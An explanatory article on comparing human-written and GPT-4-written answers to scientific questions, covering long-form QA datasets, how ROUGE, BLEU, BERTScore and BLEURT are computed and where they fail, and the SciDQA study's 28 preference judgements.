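# Comparing human-written and GPT-4-written answers to scientific questions with surface metrics and preference judgements

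## What is compared, and why long scientific answers are hard to mark

Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question with one or more paragraphs of explanation rather than a word or phrase. Readers of research papers often ask questions that need this kind of answer, such as why the experimenters chose a method or whether the result would hold on other data. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers began comparing its answers to scientific questions with people's answers. They have no answer key, so they have used two substitutes, surface metrics and preference judgements. A surface metric is an automatic score of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, which the dataset's makers treat as correct. A preference judgement is a judge's verdict on which of two answers to the same question is better.

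### Why there is no answer key

A program can mark a short answer just by comparing its words with a stored answer. In TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, the average answer is 2.0 words long. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) report this figure in *ELI5*, which introduced the first large dataset for long-form question answering, where the average answer is 130.6 words long. They describe each answer as one of several valid responses to its question, and 63% of their questions had at least one other answer that reached the minimum score in readers' votes they used as a test of quality.

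*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) gives "What causes traffic?" as an example of a question with many plausible answers. One good answer might describe how a single driver's braking passes back down a line of cars. Another might compare the number of vehicles with the number of lanes, and a third might liken the road to a funnel full of rice. A transport engineer could accept all three, though the answers would share few words.

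A long answer can also be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. The volunteers who compared pairs of answers for Krishna and colleagues said in interviews that they had particular trouble when part of an answer was correct and the rest contradicted or repeated it.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, paid experts in seven fields to choose between two answers and explain the choice. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but keep hair at the sides. A language model's answer named a hormone as one cause and exposure to the sun and other environmental factors as another. A Reddit user's answer proposed a single theory, about a band of tissue tightening over the skull. The expert chose the model's answer because it covered more causes, but added that both answers had left out genetics, a third major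 cause. A record of the expert's choice alone would not show that the preferred answer was incomplete.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

Suppose a paper describes a program that finds cracks in bridges from drone photographs. The team left out the photographs taken at dusk because long exposures had blurred them, and the program's error rate then fell from 9% to 6%. A reader asks why the team left out these photographs and whether that changed the error rate. Each answer below has one fault.

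| Answer | Fails on | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| "The team left them out because rain had streaked the lens. The error rate then fell from 9% to 6%." | Accuracy | The reason is false. |
| "The team left them out because long exposures had blurred them." | Completeness | Half of the question has no answer. |
| "Long exposures had blurred them, and without them the error rate fell from 9% to 6%. The drone weighed 900 grams, and its pilots all held licences." | Relevance | The second sentence may be true, but nobody wanted to know it. |
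| "Blur, exposure long at dusk, is why out. Error rate it was 9%, them without, to 6% fell." | Fluency | The facts are all there, but the reader has to dig for them. |

Someone who hasn't read the paper can spot the last three faults but not the first, because the answer about the rain reads as smoothly as a correct one and covers both halves of the question.

In this literature, an accurate answer is a true one if the question is about the world, and one that the paper supports if the question is about a paper. An answer can meet one standard and not the other, since papers contain mistakes and a model can state something true that appears nowhere in the paper. Some researchers write "factuality" for accuracy and "comprehensiveness" for completeness, and "clarity" often means roughly what fluency means here.

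A judge who must combine all four qualities into one verdict has to decide how much each matters, and competent judges decide differently. Xu and colleagues had more than one expert judge the answers in four of the fields they covered. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different properties of an answer, not to careless work, and see it as a reason to doubt that "overall quality" is a single thing a judge can measure.

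### Questions and reference answers

A comparison has up to six parts: the question, the source paper (if the question is about one), the reference answer, the human answer, the model's answer and the judge. Studies differ in each part.

Fan and colleagues took their questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations in simple language. The questions have no source paper, and the reference answer is the one with the most votes. Datasets about research papers differ mainly in how much of the paper the questioner had read.

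Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, built QASPER from questions written by people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The question writers saw only a paper's title and abstract, so many of their questions are general. In a sample of 200, a third would fit most papers in the field ("What datasets do they use?"). The answers are also short, and those that annotators copied from the paper average 14.4 words, which makes QASPER a borderline case of long-form question answering.

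For *QASA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) had their questioners read or skim the body of the paper, and also invited authors to write questions about their own work. They sorted the questions into three types. Surface questions check a basic concept, testing questions call for an example, a quantity or a comparison, and deep questions concern causes, goals and reasons. Deep questions made up 39.4% of the total. Annotators answered each question by writing a short rationale from each relevant paragraph and then combining the rationales into one passage.

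Peer reviewers, the experts who examine a paper before publication, usually care about the answers to their questions, while annotators paid to write questions may not. Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) therefore collected questions from reviews for *PeerQA* and asked the papers' authors to answer them. Singh, Sarkar and Cohan (2024) also drew on reviews for *SciDQA*, using the authors' original replies as reference answers.

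| Dataset | Who asks | What the questioner has read | Who writes the reference answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Reddit users | No particular paper | Reddit users | 272,000 questions |
| QASPER | NLP practitioners | Title and abstract | Other NLP practitioners | 5,049 questions |
| QASA | AI practitioners and papers' authors | Some or all of the paper | AI practitioners and papers' authors | 1,798 question-answer pairs |
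| PeerQA | Peer reviewers | The whole paper | The paper's authors | 579 question-answer pairs |

A reference answer may be incorrect. Fan and colleagues read 500 of their reference answers and found that 94.5% fully addressed the question. Dasigi and colleagues checked 100 questions that several annotators had answered and judged only 75.8% of the answers correct, although the annotators had passed a qualification exam or had extra training. At least one answer was correct for 98 of the 100 questions. They therefore gave nearly every test question more than one reference, and they score a model against whichever reference it matches best. With a single reference, an accurate answer could lose marks for differing from an incorrect one.

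Having the paper's own authors write the reference solves part of this problem, since they know the work best. But Baumgärtner and colleagues relied on volunteers, some of whom wrote clear answers while others gave little detail. To make the answers more even in quality, they added rephrasings by GPT-4. These are harmless for many purposes, but they complicate this comparison because a GPT-4 answer may resemble a GPT-4 rephrasing only in style.

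### Who answers and who judges

When a dataset already has reference answers, researchers add another human answer to get a baseline for similarity scores. A competent person who answers the same question in different words will not score 100, and without knowing what that person does score, nobody can tell whether a model's 50 is poor or excellent.

To estimate human performance on QASPER, Dasigi and colleagues took the test questions with at least three reference answers, scored each answer against the others as if a model had written it, and averaged the results. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the share of words that two answers have in common. People scored 60.9, 27 points above the best model of 2021. Dasigi and colleagues treat the human score as an estimated ceiling for models on this measure, but also as a lower bound on what people can do. Each person's answer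 was compared with only two references, while a model's is compared with three, and an expert researcher would probably have beaten the practitioners who wrote the answers. If a model scored 60.9, its answers would resemble the references about as much as one practitioner's answer resembles another's, but the model would not necessarily know as much as a practitioner.

In a preference judgement, the judge instead chooses between the human answer and the GPT-4 answer, so it matters a good deal who wrote the human one. The writer might be a Reddit user who picked the question because the topic was familiar, or an annotator working through a paper that someone else assigned. It also matters how much time the writer had. Dasigi and colleagues paid annotators by the hour rather than by the question, so that they had no reason to hurry, and let them skip questions they did not feel comfortable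 answering.

Few researchers report such conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those 49 states a time limit. Text benchmarks may do better, but the audit did not cover them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what a reader would need: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use.

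The main variable for the model is whether it was given the paper. Singh and colleagues tested models with the question alone, with the title and abstract added, with a few retrieved passages, and with the full text. GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, averaged 48.5 out of 100 across their metrics with the question alone and 54.0 with the full text. This gap is small for a test of reading. The model may have answered from general knowledge, or its training data may have included the papers or even the reviews.

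Xu and colleagues guarded against that second possibility by choosing questions posted between July and December 2021, after the training data for their model, a version of GPT-3, ended. They instructed the model to write "a long answer", with examples and references where necessary. The human writers had no such instruction, and this difference can affect the length and detail of an answer regardless of what the writer knows.

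The judge may be a person or a language model (an "LLM judge"). Krishna and colleagues had volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compare answers about history, politics and biology. The volunteers spent about two minutes on each pair and could consult Wikipedia, but still said that people who knew the subject would be better judges of correctness. The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired held at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, including writing a justification. Their 260 judgements cost $845. The time and money required make quicker, less knowledgeable judges or a language model attractive to anyone who wants thousands of judgements.

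### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text, according to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2023). According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of documents, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the training data included a paper or Reddit thread that a researcher later used to test GPT-4.

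GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single network handles text, images and sound. OpenAI reported in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on English text and code at half the price. The two probably perform similarly when answering written questions in English, but they are separate models, so a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. GPT-4o is also used as an LLM judge of other models' answers.

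OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-4 versions and 14 January 2027 for the remaining general-purpose GPT-4o versions, according to its *Deprecations* page. It now directs users of these models to the much stronger GPT-6 family. The newest general models in that family, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, date from 17 November 2026, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

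## How surface metrics are computed and what they count

A program computes a surface metric from only the answer and the reference answer, without using the question or the source paper. An error therefore lowers the score only if it makes the wording less like the reference's, and a correct answer also scores lower if its wording differs from the reference's.

Suppose a reader asks why a paper's model uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The reference answer is "the model uses dropout because it lowers the test error", where test error is the rate of mistakes on data the model did not see in training. A false answer copies this sentence but changes "lowers" to "raises". A true paraphrase reads "adding dropout reduces mistakes on unseen data".

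### ROUGE

Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced this family of overlap scores in 2004 to mark machine-written summaries against human ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. For either score, a program lists the units in each text, counts the matches (using each unit of the reference only once) and divides:

$$P = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{units in the answer}} \qquad R = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{units in the reference}} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

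Precision, P, is the share of the answer that also occurs in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. F1 combines them and is low unless both are fairly high.

The false answer and the reference have ten words each and share nine, so ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Each has nine bigrams. The changed word appears in two of them, "it lowers" and "lowers the", which leaves seven matches and a ROUGE-2 of 0.78. The paraphrase has seven words and shares only "dropout" with the reference, so its precision is 1/7, its recall is 1/10 and its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.12. It shares no bigram with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.

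Lin originally defined these scores as recall alone, and the "RO" in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented". That was reasonable for summaries with a set length, such as 100 words, because a system could not raise its recall by writing more. Answers to questions seldom have a set length, and researchers now usually report F1. A score labelled just "ROUGE-1" could be recall, precision or F1, which can differ widely for a long answer.

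ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the LCS length divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the LCS length divided by the length of the reference. Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L over ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score, but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50. The second scores lower on ROUGE-L because its reversed word order reduces the LCS from three words to two.

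In the dropout example, the shared words appear in the same order as in the reference. The LCS of the false answer and the reference is nine words long, so ROUGE-L is 0.90, the same as ROUGE-1. The paraphrase again scores 0.12.

### BLEU

BLEU is slightly older than ROUGE, and researchers at IBM designed it for machine translation. It computes precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words (n-grams, where n is the length of the run). It also "clips" the counts, so that an n-gram counts as a match no more often than it occurs in the reference. For example, the dropout reference contains "the" twice, so the answer "the the the the" gets a single-word precision of 2/4 instead of the 4/4 it would get without clipping.

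BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4} \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/a} & \text{if } a < r \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the length of the answer and *r* is the length of the reference. The penalty is there because precision alone would favour very short answers. For example, the one-word answer "dropout" has a word precision of 1.

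For the false answer, the four precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Their product is 0.1875, whose fourth root is 0.66, and there is no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal. BLEU is lower than ROUGE here because changing a word in the middle of a sentence stops several n-grams from matching. The size of the loss depends on where the change falls, not on how it affects the meaning. If the answer had kept "lowers" and changed the last word, "error", only one n-gram of each length would have failed to match, and BLEU would have been 0.88.

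The paraphrase gets a BLEU of 0. It has no bigram in common with the reference, so its bigram precision is 0, which makes the product of the four precisions 0. Many sound answers would also score 0 if researchers scored them one at a time. BLEU was meant for a whole test set, where the program adds up the matches from all the sentences before dividing. For single sentences, researchers use "smoothed" versions, which replace zero counts with a small number. Different smoothing methods can give the same answer different scores.

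| Metric | False answer ("raises") | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.78 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.66 | 0 |

The usual clean-up steps make little difference. Lin also tested ROUGE after stemming, which cuts words to their stems, and after removing stop words such as "the" and "it". Stemming would let "lowers" match "lowered", but not "reduces". Without stop words, the reference has six words left, and ROUGE-1 is 0.83 for the false answer and 0.17 for the paraphrase. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Ganesan (2018) lists its failure to account for synonyms as one reason ROUGE misjudges how much content a text covers.

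### BERTScore and BLEURT

An overlap score counts matching words, so it gives "lowers" no credit as a synonym for "reduces". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model, either BERT or one of its relatives, turns each word in both texts into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and on the words around it. (Strictly, it does this for pieces of words.) The program then compares every word in the answer with every word in the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each word keeps only its best match, and the program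 averages these:

$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{u \in x} \max_{v \in \hat{x}} \cos(u, v) \qquad P = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{v \in \hat{x}} \max_{u \in x} \cos(u, v)$$

In these formulas, *x* is the reference, *x̂* is the answer, *r* and *a* are their lengths in words, and cos(*u*, *v*) is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the words *u* and *v*. F1 combines precision and recall as before. Researchers can also give rare words more weight.

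Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow part of the possible range. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, then rescaled each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of answers, but a raw score in one paper can't be compared directly with a rescaled score in another.

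BERTScore should raise the dropout paraphrase's score considerably, because it can match "reduces" with "lowers" and "mistakes" with "error", and may find some similarity between "unseen" and "test". But the false answer should still score high. Nine of its ten words are identical to the reference's and have nearly the same neighbours, so their similarities should stay close to 1. Even if the similarity between "raises" and "lowers" were 0, the average would be about 0.90. That similarity is probably much higher than 0, because BERT learns its vectors partly by filling gaps in sentences, and the two words fit many of the same gaps. To overtake the false answer, the paraphrase would need an average best match above 0.90 with only one word in common with the reference. BERTScore therefore probably narrows the gap but still ranks the false answer higher.

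BERTScore may handle changes of order better than BLEU does. If an answer changes "A because B" to "B because A", and A and B are long phrases, most of the n-grams stay the same and BLEU falls only a little. Zhang and colleagues argue that context-dependent vectors capture such a swap. They also tested BERTScore on sentence pairs chosen to be hard for similarity measures, and it performed better than the other metrics.

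BLEURT scores a candidate sentence with a trained model instead of a fixed matching formula. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT to read a reference and a candidate together and predict the rating a person would give the candidate. The human ratings came from an annual machine-translation contest, and training reduced the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

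Only 5,360 ratings were available for the 2017 contest, so Sellam and colleagues added an earlier stage of training. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by blanking out words and letting BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words. For each pair of original and altered passages, the model learned to predict signals that included BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and another model's estimate of whether the two contradict each other.

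The contradiction signal lets BLEURT penalize "raises" in a way the other three metrics cannot, but it is hard to tell from the design how large the penalty would be. The same stage of training also teaches BLEURT to predict BLEU and ROUGE, whose scores change little when the word is changed, and the final stage fits it to ratings of translated news. Sellam and colleagues warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. The same concern applies to using BLEURT on answers by GPT-4, which was released three years after BLEURT.

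ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT cannot correct for an error in the reference answer. If the reference mistakenly contained "raises", the false answer would match it exactly and get full marks from ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, and there would be no basis for a lower BLEURT score either.

The newer metrics, BERTScore and BLEURT, agree clearly better than BLEU with human ratings of single translated sentences. On the 2017 contest data, Sellam and colleagues report average correlations with those ratings of 0.48 for BLEU, 0.77 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.82 for BLEURT. The gain may not carry over to paragraphs. In *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024), which covers long answers in English and Chinese, BERTScore matched the experts' verdicts 53.3% of the time and ROUGE-1 52.6%.

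### The effect of length

Suppose a reference has 100 words. A 100-word answer that shares 40 of them has a precision and recall of 0.40, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.40. A 300-word answer that shares 60 has a recall of 0.60 but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.30. The longer answer matches more of the reference but has a lower F1, so ranking the answers by recall instead would reverse their order.

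F1 equals 2*m*/(*a* + *r*), where *m* is the number of matches and *a* and *r* are the lengths of the answer and the reference. Adding words to an answer raises F1 only if the share of new words that match is greater than *m*/(*a* + *r*), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, more than one new word in five has to match. In the example, the longer answer has 200 more words but only 20 more matches, or one match for every ten added words.

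An answer with a low score gains from extra length more easily than one with a high score. Krishna and colleagues shortened answers from a system they had built and scored them with ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100. The first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4. Half of each answer scored 23.4, and the full answers, which averaged 187 tokens, scored 24.4. Repeating the first tenth until it reached the full length raised the score only to 18.2.

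Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, found the opposite in answers from seven newer language models, where longer answers tended to get lower overlap scores. Both results are consistent with the formula. At a score of 24, added text raises the score if more than about 12% of it matches the reference, and words like "the" and "of" can supply much of that. Once an answer is much longer than its reference, few words in the reference remain unmatched, and further text mostly lowers precision.

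Ganesan gives an example of a summary that captured the essential content but got a low F1, partly because it also contained the remark "Hmmm, this was actually a gift to my girlfriend". Most readers would agree that this remark deserves a small deduction, but a program that counts words would deduct just as much for a relevant caveat of the same length. If GPT-4's answers are typically longer than the human answers in a study, length will cause some of the difference in their scores, and the scores alone won't show how much.

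### Dependence on the reference

A reference answer is one person's choice of what to mention and how to word it, so an answer is penalised for adding a correct point that the reference omits. Suppose an answer to the dropout question repeats the reference exactly and then adds "and adds almost no computing time", which is another correct reason. None of the six new words occurs in the reference, so ROUGE-1 falls from 1 to 0.77, below the false answer's 0.90.

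Style also affects the score. One researcher writes "our network generalises better" where another writes "the model has a lower test error", and an answer scores higher if its writer shares the reference author's habits. This can favour either the human or the GPT-4 answers, depending on who wrote the references and whether anyone edited them afterwards.

Using several references reduces the problem. Lin's method, which QASPER also uses, keeps the best score an answer gets against any of them. Lin's program also leaves out each reference in turn and averages the results, so that people and machines are scored against the same number of references, which they were not on QASPER. Datasets that draw on authors' replies to reviewers, like SciDQA, usually have only one reply to use as a reference, so the score depends on one person's wording.

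Good human answers can score far below 100 even with several references. On QASPER, where answers are mostly short, practitioners reached a word-overlap F1 of 60.9 against one another. Krishna and colleagues did a similar calculation for ELI5, the Reddit dataset, with about 12 reference answers per question. The longest answer scored an F1 of 26.7 against the others. The difference probably reflects how long and open-ended the answers are more than how good they are. Reddit users can also read earlier replies before they write, and may deliberately say something different.

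### Copying the question

Krishna and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L with texts that no reader would accept as an answer. One was the question copied five times. Another was an answer picked at random from the training set, written for a different question. They compared these with answers from real systems and from humans. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, on the ELI5 validation set.

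| Text scored as the answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Output of RAG, a 2020 system that retrieves documents and writes from them | 16.1 |
| A random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| Output of BART + DPR, another retrieval system from 2020 | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Output of the system Krishna's team built | 24.4 |
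| The two most similar human answers to the same question, scored against each other | 26.2 |

Copying the question beat both 2020 systems. On a separate test set it scored 16.9, above RAG (14.1) but below BART + DPR (17.4). Copying works because a question contains many of the names and nouns that a good answer will repeat. With five copies, the longest common subsequence can also include words from different copies, which makes it easier to match the order in the reference.

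The random answers get their score from common words and the forum's shared style. For one question about protecting electronics, a random answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, while a person's answer to the question, with practical advice on sealing the metal container, scored 18.6.

The result most damaging to ROUGE-L is that Krishna and colleagues' own system scored higher on it than the human answers, by 24.4 to 21.2, although volunteers usually preferred the human answers. The volunteers saw a question with the system's answer and the longest human answer, in random order, and judged which answered it better. Of 203 judgements, 138 (68%) favoured the human answer, 29 (14%) favoured the system's and 36 were ties. The volunteers reported that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one of them eventually went off topic.

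The systems in these tests date from 2020 and 2021 and wrote much worse answers than GPT-4, let alone current models, so the ranking doesn't show how machines and people compare today. The tests are still useful for interpreting ROUGE-L scores. An irrelevant answer gets 16 and the two most similar human answers get 26, so every difference in quality that ROUGE-L could detect on this dataset had to fit into about ten points. A reader who sees a ROUGE-L of 22 needs to know what an irrelevant answer would have scored on the same questions. Few papers report that score, although it takes very little computation.

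### What overlap scores were built for

ROUGE and BLEU are still useful during development. Lin estimated that even a simple human evaluation of the systems at the Document Understanding Conference, a summarisation contest, would take more than 3,000 hours. An overlap score takes seconds to compute, costs nothing and gives the same result every time, so a team can check each new version of a system.

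Translation and summarisation also suit these scores better than open questions do. Two good translations or summaries will share many words because both must follow the same source text. Krishna and colleagues attribute ROUGE-L's failure on ELI5 partly to the lack of such a constraint.

Under those conditions, the systems' average ROUGE-L scores for 100-word summaries of single documents in the 2002 contest had a correlation of 0.99 with human graders' average scores. For 100-word summaries of several documents, the correlation was weaker, between 0.49 and 0.62 with a single reference. In both cases, the graders estimated only how much of a human-written summary each machine summary covered. The correlations are evidence that ROUGE can replace a person who compares a text with a reference, but they don't show whether it can replace one who judges whether the text is true.

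Zhang and colleagues report that, in the 2018 translation contest, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of whole systems was about 0.95 or higher for six of the seven language pairs, in both directions. Turkish was the exception, at 0.66 into English and 0.83 out of it. For single sentences, the correlation in the 2017 contest was much lower, at 0.48. A sentence may score unfairly low because of an unusual synonym, but over thousands of sentences these errors tend to cancel out, provided they affect all systems equally. They are much less likely to cancel out in a comparison of 28 answers, as in the SciDQA study. And if GPT-4 consistently writes longer answers than people, or consistently uses different vocabulary, a larger sample won't remove the bias.

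Overlap scores can also work for question answering when the question leaves little choice in how to answer it. Xian and colleagues had people rate answers for correctness and informativeness, then calculated the rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings for each of the seven models. The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.75 on WikiEval, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, but only from −0.14 to 0.29 on ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. BERTScore followed the same pattern. Questions about research papers include both sorts. Any correct answer to "Which datasets did the team use?" will repeat the same short list of names, while "Why did the team choose this method?" can have several good answers that share almost no nouns.

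## One study that used both methods: SciDQA's 28 questions

Singh and colleagues used surface metrics and preference judgements on the same answers. For 28 questions in their dataset, SciDQA, they compared an answer by a member of their team with one by GPT-4, recorded a verdict on each pair, and scored both answers against the reference. The comparison takes up one paragraph and one small table in a paper that is mostly about building the dataset and ranking language models on it. The paper has two versions, a preprint and one in the EMNLP conference proceedings. The results for the 28 questions are the same in both, but the main results differ, and comparing the versions helps to explain some odd numbers.

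### From peer reviews to test questions

The questions come from OpenReview, a website where some conferences publish peer reviews and the authors' replies. Singh and colleagues collected 11,400 papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR (2018 to 2022) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022). A text search found 18,658 discussions that seemed to contain questions and answers, and PaLM, a Google language model, extracted 26,085 question-answer pairs from them.

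Many of these questions were no use as a reading test. Some asked a paper's authors to fix typos, and others asked for an opinion or an experiment that nobody had run. Two of the dataset's authors went through 7,000 pairs and kept the 2,937 whose answers they thought a reader could find in the paper. They first both labelled the same 200 pairs and agreed on 85% of them. After that, only one of them labelled each pair.

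They also edited the questions and replies they kept, putting them into the third person, adding context that a question needed to make sense on its own, and renumbering the citations so that a model couldn't find the answer by searching for a citation number. Authors often revise a paper in response to a reviewer, so the researchers recorded whether each answer belonged to the submitted version or the final one. If the reply gave no clue, they assumed the submitted version.

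SciDQA's reference answers are authors' replies that the dataset's makers edited, and one of those makers wrote the human answers to the 28 questions. Someone who has edited hundreds of replies into a common style may well write in that style too, which would raise the human scores a little. Singh and colleagues don't say whether the writer had seen the reference answers to these questions while building the dataset.

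The reference answers average 105 words and the questions 24. About 14% of the questions depend on a table, 11% on another paper and 7% on a figure. Copying a passage from the paper would seldom reproduce the reference answer closely, since only a quarter of the reference answers share more than 80% of their words with a passage in the paper, compared with 52% in QASA.

### The 28 comparisons

For each question, one of SciDQA's authors read the paper and wrote an answer. SciDQA calls these answers "author-written", but the writer was an author of the dataset, not of the papers in it. The writer found the task fairly hard, especially for papers outside their own field. GPT-4 presumably had the full text of each paper, since the main results include GPT-4 only in that condition.

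The judge saw the question, the reference answer, the human answer and GPT-4's answer, and considered completeness, accuracy and fluency. The table lists the verdicts and the reasons Singh and colleagues give for them.

| Verdict | Share of the 28 | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 32% | GPT-4 is good enough for simpler questions |
| Human preferred | 29% | Mainly factual errors by GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 preferred | 21% | Mostly papers outside the human writer's field |
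| Neither acceptable | 18% | Complex questions in particular |

Singh and colleagues give plausible reasons but no counts to support them. They report no measure of how hard the questions were, so the link between ties and simple questions is only their impression. A judge might also call a tie because they couldn't tell which answer was right.

One person with training in machine learning wrote the human answers, which covered papers from across the discipline. If GPT-4 won mostly on papers unfamiliar to that person, a specialist in each field would probably have won some of those comparisons. The human answers are a reasonable stand-in for those of a graduate student reading outside their speciality, but not for those of an expert.

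The "neither acceptable" verdicts are harder to interpret. The writer had read the paper and still gave an unsatisfactory answer to nearly one question in five. The writer may have misunderstood those papers. Or the paper may not have contained the answer, either because its authors drew on knowledge they had not written down, or because the answer appeared only in the final version and the annotators had assumed the submitted one. The annotators tried to filter out such questions, but one person checked most of them, so some probably got through.

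Seeing the reference answer helps a judge who hasn't read the paper notice a false reason. But the verdict then depends on the reference, as the surface scores do, and the judge might mark a correct reason as an error because the reference omits it. Agreement between the verdicts and the scores would therefore be weaker evidence than if the judge had worked from the paper alone.

### What Singh and colleagues don't report

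The largest gap concerns the judging. Singh and colleagues write that "the authors" compared the answers, but don't say which of them did or how many judged each pair. They also don't mention hiding which answer came from GPT-4 or varying the order, as Krishna and colleagues did. If the person who wrote the human answers also judged them, hiding the labels would have made no difference, because people recognise their own writing. That person might favour their own answers, or favour GPT-4's to avoid seeming biased.

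SciDQA also doesn't report how the 28 questions were chosen, how long the answers were, what prompt GPT-4 received, or how a judge was supposed to choose between a more complete answer and a more accurate one. It reports only one verdict per pair, so readers can't examine annotator agreement.

The human may also have had more information than the models. In the main experiments, the models read text extracted from the PDF, which included figure captions but not the figures, and they did not receive the other papers that some questions refer to. A person reading the PDF could see the figures and could have looked up the other papers. If the 28 questions resemble the whole dataset, about two depend on a figure and about three on another paper.

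### Surface scores for each verdict

Singh and colleagues then averaged five surface metrics for each answer: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT. The preprint abbreviates BLEURT to "BL", which is easy to misread as BLEU, a metric the study did not use. The conference version writes "BLRT".

The first two rows below are the averages they report, out of 100, and the third is the difference between them.

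| | Tie | Human preferred | GPT-4 preferred | Neither acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 32.5 | 30.4 | 37.0 | 34.6 |
| Human answers | 34.8 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 34.0 |
| Human minus GPT-4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

The human answers score higher in the first three columns, including the one where the judge preferred GPT-4, so a reader with only these averages would conclude that the human had won all three groups. Weighting the columns by their share of the verdicts gives overall averages of 35.3 for the human and 33.2 for GPT-4.

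Scores for irrelevant answers would have helped to show whether two points is a lot. Singh and colleagues didn't include any, but their conference version has a useful substitute, which is a comparison on the same five metrics across the whole dataset. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, averaged 28.8 when given only the question. GPT-4, a far larger model, averaged 30.2 with the full paper. The gap of only 1.4 points suggests that the average is a very crude measure of whether an answer is right.

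The "neither acceptable" column shows the same pattern. The answers in this column, where the judge rejected both, average 34.3, while answers that won or tied average 34.5. For GPT-4 alone, the rejected answers scored about two points higher than the tied ones. Using this score to filter out bad answers would have removed about as many good ones.

Both writers also score highest in the same column. GPT-4's lowest and highest column averages differ by 6.6 points and the human's by 4.5, while the two writers' averages never differ by more than 4.0 within a column. This suggests that the score depends more on the question, and on how its reference answer is worded, than on who wrote the answer.

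We can only guess why the high scores fall on the questions where the judge preferred GPT-4. Those questions were mostly about papers outside the human writer's field, and a writer who is unsure of a subject may stay close to the paper's wording, which would bring the human answers closer to the reference. The high scores could also be due to chance, because the group contains only about six questions. If five of GPT-4's answers scored 34 and one scored 52, the average would be 37.0. A single reference that is unusually easy to match would raise both writers' averages.

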